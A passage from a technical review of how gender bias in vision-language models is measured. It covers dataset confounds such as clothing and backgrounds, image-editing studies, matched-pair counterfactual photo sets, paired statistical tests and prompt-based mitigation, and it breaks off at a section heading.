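Clothing is difficult to assign to either path. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a possible confound. If a model credits people in suits with more skills, and more of the men in the photographs wear suits, the result can look like gender bias even though the model is responding to the suits. But viewers also use clothes to judge whether someone is a man or a woman, so removing every difference in clothing would remove part of perceived gender. A tester should decide beforehand whether clothing counts as a confound.

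### Gender cues in photo collections

Confounds are common in the photographs researchers use for these tests. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers to guess gender from altered versions of the pictures in COCO and OpenImages, another large collection. It measured their success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random picture of a woman higher for "woman" than a random picture of a man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

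With the person completely covered by a rectangle, the AUC was still 70.8 percent for COCO and about 63 percent for OpenImages. A list of the objects in each COCO picture gave 75.4 percent. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and hair driers and handbags with women. Even the average amounts of red, green and blue in the whole picture gave 58 percent. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. Women filled 18 percent of the picture on average and men 13 percent.

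Some of the link between objects and gender in COCO may come from the labels. Meister and colleagues took the gender labels from the captions, whose writers sometimes guessed, as with Bhargava's motorcyclist, whose gender could not be identified. Such guesses would make motorcycles look like a better clue to gender than they are. Meister and colleagues also don't claim that a model describing the pictures uses any of these cues.

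Hirota and colleagues repeated this kind of test on four collections used to measure gender bias: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They balanced the numbers of women and men and gave each classifier only one kind of information. They shrank the picture to 8 by 8 pixels to test colour and kept only coarse information about brightness to test lighting. They used a list from an automatic detector to test objects and blacked out the person to test background. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, where chance is 50.

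| Photographs | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

The object list was the best predictor in all four collections, while the accuracy from lighting was close to chance in all but PHASE. However, the objects included clothes as well as things around the person. An example in the study lists a skirt and a shoe, so some of the object list's 70.6 to 81.3 percent accuracy probably comes from clothes.

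### Editing the surroundings

A classifier can find a cue that has no effect on a vision-language model. To check whether these cues affected the models, Hirota and colleagues edited the photographs and measured gender bias before and after. They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, using a question format from Girrbach and colleagues. The 81 questions covered 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 jobs. A typical question was "Is the person in this image selfish?", and the model could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

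The bias score, YGap, is the difference between the shares of "yes" answers for men and for women:

$$\text{YGap}=\frac{\text{"yes" answers for men}}{\text{all answers for men}}-\frac{\text{"yes" answers for women}}{\text{all answers for women}}.$$

If a model answers "yes" for 42 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women, YGap is −0.03, or −3 percentage points. The sign shows which group received more "yes" answers but not which group benefited, because the questions cover both good and bad traits.

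The researchers made four kinds of edit, each at three strengths:

- Colour: they shifted the hue of the whole picture by up to 10, 20 or 30 units on a scale of 0 to 255.
- Lighting: they changed the brightness by the same amounts.
- Objects: they blacked out 10, 20 or 30 percent of the detected objects, chosen at random, but never the person.
- Background: they blurred everything except the person, with a blur radius of 10, 25 or 40.

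People looked at 200 of the most strongly edited photographs to check that the edits had not changed perceived gender. Their answers matched the original labels at least 99.5 percent of the time.

They then calculated how far each edit had moved the score, as a percentage of its original value:

$$\Delta=100\times\left|\frac{\text{YGap}_{\text{original}}-\text{YGap}_{\text{edited}}}{\text{YGap}_{\text{original}}}\right|.$$

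Some changes were very large. Weak blurring changed LLaVA-OneVision's YGap on COCO-gender by 165.84 percent, and blacking out 10 percent of the objects changed Qwen2-VL's YGap on FACET by 40.98 percent. Colour usually had a smaller effect, and lighting mostly changed the YGap by less than 10 percent.

The researchers also tested five CLIP-type models on image search, using prompts such as "A photo of a doctor". They scored how far the top 1,000 results departed from an equal split between women and men. Blurring again caused the largest changes. For one model on PHASE, weak blurring raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.25. With natural logarithms, this corresponds to the more common gender's share of results rising from about 60 to 64 percent.

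Hirota and colleagues conclude that current evaluations measure models' responses to these other features "rather than actual gender bias". Their results show that the surroundings clearly affect the scores, but not that the surroundings caused most of the original gaps.

### Large percentages of small gaps

Because $\Delta$ divides by the original gap, a small change in a tiny gap can produce a large percentage. If YGap rises from 0.006 to 0.016, it increases by 167 percent but by only one percentage point. The study excluded gaps below 0.005 for this reason, but a gap of 0.006 would still be included.

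The published scores show how much this matters:

| Model and photographs | Edit | YGap before (points) | YGap after (points) | Change (points) | Δ (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Weak blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 165.84 |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | Weak blur | 3.82 | 4.92 | 1.10 | 28.85 |
| Qwen2-VL, COCO-gender | 10% of objects hidden | 2.80 | 2.25 | 0.55 | 19.62 |
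| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects hidden | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 40.98 |

Hiding objects changed Qwen2-VL's score by about a quarter of a percentage point on FACET and twice as much on COCO-gender. The relative change, $\Delta$, was 41 percent on FACET and half that on COCO-gender. No edit at any strength changed any model's YGap by more than about 2.1 points.

Percentage points also allow a fairer comparison of the edits. Across the 19 combinations of model and photo collection for which the study reports $\Delta$, the original gaps averaged 1.7 points, ignoring their signs.

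| Edit | Average change, weakest edit (points) | Average change, strongest edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Colour | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Objects | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Background | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The ranking is the same as with $\Delta$, so small starting gaps do not explain why objects and backgrounds matter more than lighting. The averages are large enough to matter for gaps of this size, but they are much less dramatic than a change of 166 percent.

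The study's claim that edits "drastically alter" the ranking of models has a similar weakness. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when more objects were hidden. But its original gap was 0.65 points, close to EAGLE's 0.68 and mPLUG-Owl3's 0.72, so a small change was enough to reorder the three models. InternVL-2.5 had an even smaller gap, 0.00, and was one of the cases the study left out.

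A gap of zero can be misleading because YGap combines all 81 questions. If a model answers "yes" to "construction worker" 10 points more often for men and to "nurse" 10 points more often for women, the two differences cancel out. Girrbach and colleagues avoided this by testing each question separately. In three models from the older InternVL2 series, they found a statistically significant difference between women and men for more than 80 percent of jobs. They cropped many photographs to the person and removed those that appeared to show a job. The background is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences, though clothing still could.

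### What an edit changes besides the confound

If the background had caused a gap between women and men, removing background detail should usually shrink the gap. But weak blurring widened it in 11 of the 19 cases, including the one with the 166 percent change. The original backgrounds may have partly hidden a difference in how the model treats women and men, or the blur may have affected the answers in some other way. Hiding 10 percent of the objects reduced the gap in 13 of the 19 cases, which fits a confound better. $\Delta$ does not show whether a gap shrank or grew.

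Black patches can also disturb a model regardless of what they cover. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random parts of photographs and found that an older type of image classifier increasingly answered "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton" because it was responding to the pattern of the patches. A newer type, the vision transformer, was much more stable when the researchers removed the patches from its input. Vision-language models generally use transformers to encode images, but Hirota and colleagues painted the objects black, so the models still received the black areas as input.

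The lighting edits don't rule out this explanation, because they were much milder. A shift of 10 units changes brightness by about 4 percent of the full scale, while a blur can make a room unrecognisable. Lighting may have had little effect because it is unrelated to gender, as the researchers argue, or because the pictures hardly changed. A better control would black out areas of the same size that contain no objects. If that changed the score as much as hiding objects did, the black patches themselves would be the likely cause.

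For the six models, the correlation between how well a feature reveals gender and how far editing it moves the score ($\Delta$) was only 0.31, so the feature's link with gender accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in $\Delta$. For the CLIP-type models, the correlation was 0.54, so the link accounts for about 29 percent.

$\Delta$ can be large even when an edit changes only the background and the background is not a confound. Suppose half of the women and half of the men stand in hospital corridors and the rest in front of a plain wall. When asked whether the person is suited to be a nurse, a model answers "yes" for 60 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men in corridors, and for 10 percent of each group at the wall. Overall, it answers "yes" for 35 percent of the women and 15 percent of the men, a YGap of −20 points. If blurring makes every background as uninformative as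 the wall, both shares fall to 10 percent, YGap falls to zero and $\Delta$ is 100 percent.

The backgrounds in this example were the same for women and men, so they could not have caused the gap by themselves. The model stereotyped women only when the setting suggested a hospital. Hirota and colleagues argue mathematically that editing a feature has little effect unless the feature is correlated with gender. They assume that an edit leaves the overall mix of backgrounds unchanged, but blurring every photograph changes that mix.

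Comparing unedited photographs avoids the problems with masks and blurring. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) sorted real photographs by whether they contained a cue that often accompanies an object, such as a bird feeder for a bird, then asked five models about objects that were absent. The models wrongly reported COCO objects about 5 to 23 times as often when the strongest cue found for each object was present as when it was absent. Choosing the strongest of many cues exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the result shows that surroundings can lead a model to report things that are not there.

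When Hosseini and colleagues instead removed the object's visual tokens from photographs that did contain it, the error rates were higher still. For Qwen2-VL on COCO, the error rate with the cue present rose from 13.5 to 35.3 percent. They suggest this is because the altered images are unlike anything in the models' training data. A tester could apply their approach to job words by comparing women and men in the same setting, such as hospital corridors. The approach works only for features that someone has recorded, and Hirota and colleagues point out that labelling and balancing every colour and background is nearly impossible.

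### From fixed questions to free descriptions

All the YGap results come from questions that name a trait, skill or job. Asking whether someone would make a good nurse introduces the idea of nursing, while "describe this person" does not. The background could matter more in a description, because a corridor or an X-ray sign is one of the few things that might suggest a job. It could also matter less, because a model can describe the corridor without guessing a job. The study does not show which is true, and it did not test the larger models behind commercial chatbots.

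Editing a photograph can also change which statements in a description are correct. If a tester blacks out a handbag, the photograph no longer supports the statement "she is carrying a handbag". Shifting the hue changes the colour of the person's clothes as well as the background, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that pink or blue clothing alone can change a model's internal gender score. Changing only the background's colour is therefore a better way to test the effect of the surroundings.

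Filling a gap in a photograph with generated content looks more natural than leaving a black patch, but it can cause worse errors. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers masked the centre of photographs and had an image generator fill it in. One caption changed from "a man in a blue shirt" to "a woman in a blue shirt". The generator may have redrawn the person, so the new caption could correctly describe the edited picture. Captions changed less when the researchers blurred the centre before filling it in than when they masked it completely.

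### Adding the check to an audit

Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting every bias score with its sensitivity to edits. They consider a model with a YGap of 0.05 and an average $\Delta$ of 10 percent "more reliably unbiased" than one with a YGap of 0.03 and a $\Delta$ of 50 percent. But if edits moved the scores by exactly these percentages, the second model would never have the larger gap, because its gap would lie between 0.015 and 0.045 and the first model's between 0.045 and 0.055.

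They also suggest a combined score, $\text{YGap}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$, where YGap is the size of the gap and $\Delta$ is a fraction. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much instability counts. In their example, the first model scores better only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2, so the ranking depends on the choice of weight. Reporting the gap and $\Delta$ separately avoids this problem.

For a chatbot's descriptions, the procedure could work as follows:

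1. Measure. Choose one outcome, such as the share of people called nurses when the photograph does not show their job. Calculate it for women and for men, using the same prompt for every photograph. Then repeat the run without any edits to find out how much the result varies by chance.
2. Perturb. Make one kind of edit at a time, such as blurring the background or hiding objects, and leave the person and their clothes untouched. As a control, hide areas of the same size that contain no objects. Ask viewers who have not seen the originals to confirm that the person's perceived gender is still the same.
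3. Measure again. Get new descriptions and check each claim against the edited photograph.
4. Report both. Give the shares for women and men before and after each edit, and the change in percentage points, including its direction. To estimate the uncertainty, draw new random samples from the photographs many times and recalculate the results, always keeping each photograph together with its edited versions.

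The following invented results are for 500 women and 500 men who work in hospitals:

| Photographs | Women called nurses | Men called nurses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 6% | 12 points |
| Original, second run | 17% | 6% | 11 points |
| Empty areas hidden | 17% | 6% | 11 points |
| Objects hidden | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Background blurred | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

Blurring the background halves the gap, a far larger change than the one-point difference between the two runs. Much of the gap disappeared because the chatbot used "nurse" less for everyone once the hospital was hard to recognise. It called women nurses 3 times as often as men before the blurring and 2.5 times as often afterwards, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the background caused half of the bias. The separate shares for women and men are worth reporting because the gap alone doesn't show this.

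The remaining six points do not measure the direct effect of perceived gender either, since the women and men may still differ in clothing, pose or how much of the picture they fill. To isolate that effect, a tester needs images that differ only in perceived gender. The edited portraits in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) are meant to do this.

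## Comparing photographs that differ only in perceived gender

A matched pair is two images made alike except for the person's perceived gender. For example, both might show the same tunic, clipboard and hospital corridor, but one has a woman's face and the other a man's. Researchers also call such images counterfactuals. Matched pairs avoid most of the differences in clothes and poses that remain when researchers only blur the background or hide objects.

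If a chatbot writes "nurse" more often for the woman across many such pairs, the corridor cannot be the reason, because it is in both images. The cause must be chance or something that changed along with the person's gender, so the evidence is stronger when the images match more closely.

### How researchers make the images

Real photographs almost never come in matched pairs, so researchers use image generators. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used Midjourney to generate a picture of a person in an everyday scene, then used its "variation" command until they had four similar pictures, one each of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Their collection, PAIRS, contains 200 images of 50 scenes. They checked every set by eye and accepted small differences that would not affect how a viewer interprets the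 scene.

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *SocialCounterfactuals* to build a much larger collection. They used Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps. Changing "female doctor" to "male doctor" in the request can alter the whole picture, including the room, so they used Prompt-to-Prompt to limit this. At each step, the generator calculates which parts of the picture each word should affect, and Prompt-to-Prompt shares these calculations between the two requests. Sharing them for most of the steps keeps the pictures alike but may not let the person change enough, while sharing them for fewer steps can let other details change too.

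Howard and colleagues therefore made 100 candidates for each set, with varying amounts of sharing, and filtered them automatically. This left 170,832 images in 13,824 sets. In the largest part of the collection, each set shows twelve people in the same occupation, a woman and a man from each of six racial groups.

One filter kept only sets in which CLIP, the model that matches captions to pictures, could recognise enough of the requested characteristics. In a sample of 100 sets, this raised the share of images that fitted their captions from 90.8 to 97.5 percent. That share measures whether the images depict the right kind of person, but not whether the clothes and the room stayed the same. The filter may also favour people who look typical of their gender, because CLIP probably recognises them more easily.

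*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) starts from real photographs instead. The researchers chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They used a Google image editor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, to change the face in each photograph, producing a woman and a man from each of five racial groups. The resulting collection of 480 images is called FOCUS.

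The editor had to keep the clothes, pose, expression and background, but could change hair and accessories if the new face would otherwise look unnatural. Differences between versions of a photograph were about six times as large inside the face region as outside it. The collection leaves out the original photographs, so every comparison is between two edited images. If an edited face had been compared with an untouched one, traces of the editing could have looked like an effect of gender.

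### Two possible jobs for the same scene

Twenty of the PAIRS scenes fit two jobs, one with a higher share of women in the United States than the other. A person in scrubs, for example, could be a doctor or a nurse, and women make up 41 percent of US doctors and 89 percent of nurses. Fraser and Kiritchenko showed the images to four open models from 2023 (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4) and asked questions such as "Is this person a doctor or a nurse? Choose only one." They repeated each question three times.

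An answer scored 1 for the job with more men, −1 for the job with more women and 0 for a refusal or a different job. Each model's averages for men and for women came from 120 answers each (20 scenes, two skin colours and three runs). If a model chose the job with more men 70 times and the job with more women 40 times, and refused 10 times, its average would be (70 − 40)/120 = 0.25.

All four models scored higher for men than for women, and each difference was statistically significant in a paired t-test. All four tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. The models also tended to call men with headsets systems administrators and women with headsets receptionists, and to call men standing in a restaurant managers and women standing in one servers. Fraser and Kiritchenko caution that the results for single scenes are not robust.

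The researchers accept two kinds of answer as unbiased. If the picture does not show which job is right, a model may refuse or choose at random. If a cue other than gender or skin colour, such as a suit, makes one job more likely, the model may choose that job, provided it does so equally often for everyone. A model that calls everyone in scrubs a nurse therefore passes. In a description, "nurse" would still be an unsupported inference, so a tester needs to check each description against its photograph as well as compare the two descriptions.

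Each question offered two jobs to choose from, so the models usually picked one and refused at most 14 percent of the time. Fraser and Kiritchenko also used open-ended prompts, including a request for a detailed description, but only for ten other scenes that might suggest a crime.

One of these scenes shows a person in an orange jumpsuit near a chain-link fence. All four models associated the Black man with crime or prison, using words such as "prisoner". Three did so for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. Words such as "work" and "worker" were typical of the texts about her. For the white people, perceived gender thus seems to have changed the role from prisoner to worker. However, this is only one scene, and the texts included invented life stories as well as descriptions.

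Matched images can also reveal hallucinated details. In two scenes, mPLUG-Owl mentioned a gun that was not there when the person was Black.

### Clothing and job words in longer answers

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) used the SocialCounterfactuals images to test five open models and, on a smaller sample, GPT-4o. The five main prompts asked for a detailed description, a backstory, a self-description by the person in the picture, and keywords for the person's characteristics and personality. With additional prompts and repeated runs, the open models produced more than 57 million responses.

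To find words typical of one group, the researchers compared how often each word occurred in the texts about that group and in the texts about all the others. If $f_D$ and $f_O$ are the numbers of times a word occurs in the two bodies of text, and $N_D$ and $N_O$ are their total numbers of words, the score is

$$s=\log_2\frac{f_D/N_D}{f_O/N_O}.$$

If "receptionist" occurs 40 times in a million words about one group and 60 times in nine million words about the others, it is six times as frequent in the first, and $s$ is about 2.6. The researchers kept words that occurred at least ten times for the group and had a score of at least 1, which means they were at least twice as frequent for that group as for the others. An OpenAI model then selected the words that might refer to a stereotype. The table shows some of the results.

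| Model | People in the images | Clothing and appearance | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | Thin women | lipstick, manicured | receptionist, secretarial, nursing, hairstylist, cashier, maid |
| BakLLaVA | Thin men | none | salesman, janitor, mailman, waiter, handyman, clerk |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Young women | skirt, high-heeled, pumps | waitress, hairdresser, nurses, maid |
| LLaVA-Gemma | Latina women | high-heeled, high-waisted, bikini | waitress, housekeeper, nurse, secretary |
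| LLaVA-Gemma | Latino men | sombrero | rancher, repairman, laborers, cowboy |

Some of these differences come from English vocabulary. A model that correctly identifies a server may write "waitress" for a woman and "waiter" for a man. Differences in the use of "receptionist", "nurse" and "secretary" are more informative because these words apply to both women and men, and each set of photographs shows both in the same occupation.

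However, like the VisBias word counts, the lists do not show whether the words were correct. "Skirt", for example, may be accurate, since Stable Diffusion could generate different clothes for women and men.

The words can also be very rare. In the part of the collection that varies race and gender, each model gave about 119,000 responses to the main prompts for each group, so a word could make the list if it occurred only about once in 12,000 responses. Howard and colleagues note that most responses were neutral. However, the lists probably leave out many stereotypical words. In a check of 300 words, human annotators agreed with 82 percent of the OpenAI model's selections, but the model had selected only 29 percent of the words they considered stereotypical or offensive.

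GPT-4o produced shorter lists. The list for young women included "blouse", "cleaning" and "baking", and the list for young men was empty. Howard and colleagues warn that the smaller sample could hide rare problems and that an OpenAI model may overlook the same stereotypes when selecting words as it does when writing.

### Judgments about income and safety

The FOCUS researchers used their edited photographs for a set of tests called REFLECT. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on three tasks:

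- Comparison: the model sees two versions of the same photograph and chooses the person who seems to earn more, seems better educated or would be more comfortable to ask for directions. The study calls the last of these "perceived safety".
- Multiple choice: the model sees one image and chooses a salary bracket or a level of education.
- Salary recommendation: the model receives an image, an occupation and a short biography, and recommends an annual salary.

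REFLECT therefore tests a model's judgments rather than its descriptions. For example, a model that picks the man as the higher earner may never mention income when a user asks it to describe him.

The models favoured men on income and women on perceived safety. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to favour men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed. In a repeat of the income test with random sampling, the gender win rate was 98.6 percent, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

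The researchers asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the images the second time, and kept the comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19.2 percent of the comparisons, about seven in eight of which were refusals. The discard rate was 9 percent for education, 13 percent for income and 35 percent for perceived safety. The rate was the same for women and men, but the safety result describes only the two thirds of comparisons in which the model answered consistently.

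Discarding contradictory answers can exaggerate a preference. If a model has no preference and always picks the first image, it will choose a different person when the order changes, and the results will exclude that comparison. But this removed only about 2.4 percent of all comparisons, too few to explain a large gap.

The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem. The prompt describes the task as an academic study of stereotypes and includes the instruction "to approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others". A model that follows this instruction and has learned that men earn more on average will choose the man. This answer shows that the model has learned the stereotype, but doesn't show that it would apply the stereotype without being asked.

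The other two tasks did not include this instruction and produced weaker evidence of a gender difference. In the multiple-choice task, GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and Qwen all assigned men higher salaries on average. DeepSeek gave nearly the same answer to every image, so its averages were uninformative. The researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the source photographs to estimate uncertainty. The average gender gap was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, versus 11 of 12 in the comparison task.

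When the models also had a biography, gender had no significant overall effect on the recommended salary in any of the three models with published significance tests (p = 0.35 for GPT-5, 0.13 for Llama and 0.08 for Gemini). An overall test can miss effects that run in opposite directions for different jobs. Gemini's recommendations differed significantly by gender for cooks and lawyers, while GPT-5's did not for any of the six occupations. Howard and colleagues also found little difference between women and men when models rated job performance from 1 to 10.

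The study also gives some evidence of how much ordinary photographs can exaggerate a gender gap. The researchers compared Gemini's multiple-choice answers about the FOCUS images with its answers about the VisBias photographs, which vary in background and clothing. For each gender, they measured how far the distribution of answers differed from the distribution for everyone. With the VisBias photographs, the differences were about two to two and a half times as large for salary and about five to eight times as large for education. The two collections show different people and partly different jobs, so these ratios do not exactly measure the effect of background and clothing.

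### Whether the clothes should change too

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has argued that researchers cannot switch a person's race and keep everything else the same, because race shapes the rest of that person's life. The same objection applies to gender. Howard and colleagues accept the objection for people but reply that they change only an image. This answers part of it, since a generator can replace a face without changing the wall behind it. But someone still has to decide which parts of the image to treat as part of gender, and clothing is the hardest case.

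A test for invented or misnamed clothing should keep the clothes the same in both images, so that one label is enough for both. If the chatbot then writes "dress" for the woman and "tunic" for the man, at least one description is wrong. If the generator had given the woman a dress, both descriptions could be right.

A test with fixed clothes isolates the effect of the face, but it cannot show how the face and the clothes interact. For that, a tester needs four versions of each scene, combining a woman's or a man's face with clothes that viewers associate with women or with men. The following rates are invented:

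| Clothes | Woman called "nurse" | Man called "nurse" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with women | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Associated with men | 12% | 8% | 4 points |

A tester who used only the second kind of clothes would find a gap of 4 points and miss most of the problem. The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 16 points. If both the face and the clothes changed, the gap would be 30 − 8 = 22 points, but some of it could come from the model responding to the clothes alone. With all four versions, the tester can measure the effect of clothing separately and doesn't have to treat it as either a confound or part of perceived gender.

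Editing only the face can also leave a woman's face above a man's build, shirt and tie, and a viewer or a model might still take the person for a man. The FOCUS researchers checked a sample of their images with GPT-4o, which identified the intended gender every time. They found a gender gap in the salary answers of 0.129 for all images, 0.112 for faces that matched the gender of the person in the original photograph and 0.148 for faces that did not.

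They conclude that incongruous images are not the main cause of the gap. But keeping only the matching faces means comparing women in photographs of women with men in photographs of men, so the images are no longer matched pairs. The two figures are more useful together. If the effects of the face and of the original photograph simply add up, the effect of the face is the average of the two gaps:

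$$\frac{0.112+0.148}{2}=0.130.$$

The effect of the original photograph is half the difference between the two figures, (0.112 − 0.148)/2 = −0.018. The clothes, build and setting of the men in the original photographs therefore did not raise the salary guesses and may have lowered them slightly. This supports the researchers' conclusion for salaries, but the conclusion may not hold for the word "nurse", whose use depends more directly on clothing.

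In an additional test, the researchers gave the people in the photographs androgynous faces but left their hair, make-up and accessories unchanged. The guesses about education were almost the same as for women. Other models, by contrast, strongly defaulted to male for people without visible faces. The test used only 36 images of each kind, but the contrast suggests that a model's default can depend on the question and on which cues remain.

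### Stereotypes from the image generator

An image generator can introduce stereotypes. When it edits a photograph to change a man into a woman, it may also add make-up or a smile, make the person look younger or replace a stethoscope with a clipboard. A vision-language model that accurately describes these changes will seem to stereotype the person. Howard and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the images they used.

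Fraser and Kiritchenko reply that it is also a problem if small, irrelevant differences between the images increase a model's bias. This is reasonable for random differences, such as a slightly different wall, which should not favour one gender across many scenes, but it does not apply to differences that recur. If Midjourney gave stethoscopes to men more often than to women, a model could call more men doctors because of real evidence in the pictures.

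To check whether their findings depended on generated images, Howard and colleagues repeated part of the study with 4,934 real photographs. The pattern of offensive language was similar, with the highest scores for images of Black people. This check did not cover the clothing and job words, and the real photographs were not matched.

Starting from real photographs reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a generator still draws the new face. In FOCUS, 12.1 percent of the edited images had a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph. A smile could easily affect which person a model picks as comfortable to approach. The researchers therefore repeated the safety comparisons without these images, and the pattern of preferences across groups stayed much the same (correlation 0.94).

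They also had a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image, make new versions of twelve of the photographs. The overall distributions of multiple-choice answers changed little between the two editors, but the direction of the gender gap was less stable. For salary, the gap had the same direction with both editors in all six occupations for GPT-5, but in only three of six for Gemini and for Qwen, which is no better than chance. Each occupation had only two source photographs, so this does not show that the editor caused the gaps. Still, a result for a single occupation should not rest on one editor and a few photographs.

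One way to check for recurring differences is to cover the face and hair in every image and ask people to guess whether the person is a woman or a man. If they do better than chance, something else in the images also indicates gender. It also helps to start half of the pairs from photographs of women and half from photographs of men, so that the edited face, which fits the body less well, does not always belong to the same gender.

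### A matched-pair test for descriptions

The studies above mostly use questions, ratings or word lists. To test descriptions, a tester can take matched pairs in which the photograph does not show the person's job, ask a chatbot to "describe this person" and record whether it writes "nurse". The following results for 100 pairs are invented:

| | "Nurse" for the man | No "nurse" for the man |
|---|---|---|
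| "Nurse" for the woman | 12 | 18 |
| No "nurse" for the woman | 4 | 66 |

The chatbot calls 30 of the women and 16 of the men nurses, a gap of 14 percentage points. McNemar's exact test shows whether chance could explain the gap. In 78 pairs, the chatbot calls both people nurses or neither, perhaps because the scene suggests nursing strongly enough for both, or not at all. The test excludes these pairs because they do not favour either gender.

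That leaves 22 pairs in which the chatbot calls only one person a nurse. If perceived gender made no difference, that person would be equally likely to be the woman or the man, as with a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 in 22 tosses, in either direction:

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{22}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{22}=2\times\frac{1+22+231+1540+7315}{4\,194\,304}\approx 0.004.$$

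Chance alone would therefore produce such a result about 4 times in 1,000. A chi-squared test that ignored the pairing and compared 30 of 100 women with 16 of 100 men would give a p-value of about 0.02. The paired test gives stronger evidence here because differences between scenes affect both members of a pair.

The p-value depends only on the 22 pairs, but the size of the gap depends on all the pairs tested. If the same 18 and 4 came from 1,000 pairs, $p$ would still be 0.004, but the gap would be only 1.4 points. A tester should therefore report the gap and the number of pairs along with the p-value. The tester should also choose the words in advance, because among 20 job words unrelated to gender, about one could reach a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

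One description per image is often not enough, because many chatbots choose words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot writes "nurse" in 70 percent of its descriptions of the woman in one pair and 50 percent of its descriptions of the man. With one description of each, there is a 35 percent chance (0.7 × 0.5) that it calls only the woman a nurse, a 15 percent chance (0.3 × 0.5) that it calls only the man a nurse, and a 50 percent chance that the pair shows no difference.

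The tester can get a more precise result by describing each image, say, ten times. If $w_i$ and $m_i$ are the numbers of descriptions in pair $i$ that call the woman and the man a nurse, the average gap over $n$ pairs is

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i-m_i}{10}.$$

Ten descriptions of each image in 100 pairs do not provide 1,000 independent pairs, because all ten depend on the same details in the image. McNemar's test would treat them as independent and make the result look far more certain than it is. Instead, the tester can calculate one difference per pair, repeatedly reverse the signs of a random selection of the differences, and check how often the average is at least as far from zero as the original average. If several pairs come from the same source photograph, as in FOCUS, the tester should reverse their signs together.

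## Reducing stereotyped descriptions and checking the result

If matched pairs show that a chatbot calls women nurses more often than it does men in the same scene, a developer can try to fix it. Remedies range from adding one sentence to the prompt, which any user can do, to retraining the model, which requires access to its weights. Nearly all the evidence comes from fairly small open models. Most of it concerns gender words or answers to fixed questions, and very little concerns clothing.

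### Telling the model to describe only what is visible

An instruction such as "describe only what you can see, and do not guess anyone's gender or job" takes almost no effort to add and can be used with any chatbot. In *BioPro*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower version, which told the model not to give people a gender if the image leaves it unclear. They used one group of COCO photographs in which annotators had marked the person's gender as "unsure", for example because the person was facing away, and another in which the gender was clear. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained a gender word.

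| Model | Prompt | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No instruction | 36 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wording 1 | 22 | 62 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wording 2 | 16 | 55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | No instruction | 16 | 73 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Wording 1 | 8 | 49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Wording 2 | 7 | 39 |

Wording 2 removed just over half of the gender words from captions of the unclear photographs. It also removed gender words from captions of the clear photographs, about a third of them for LLaVA-1.5 and almost half for LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-NeXT therefore became more neutral in general and only slightly better at telling the two kinds of photograph apart. The figures count every gender word, whether or not it was correct.

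Asking a model to correct itself is less reliable. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between two jobs for a person, such as lawyer and legal secretary, then told them to remove any bias from their first answer. The gender gap grew in two of the models and shrank slightly in the third. Asking the models to explain possible biases in the options before choosing reduced the gap in all three, but accuracy fell by more than six percentage points in two of them. That method also needs a list of options, which a request for a description does not include.

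These studies did not test whether an instruction stops chatbots from inventing clothes. It may not, since Vo and colleagues found that telling models to rely only on the image hardly helped them count the legs of altered animals.

### Examples in the prompt

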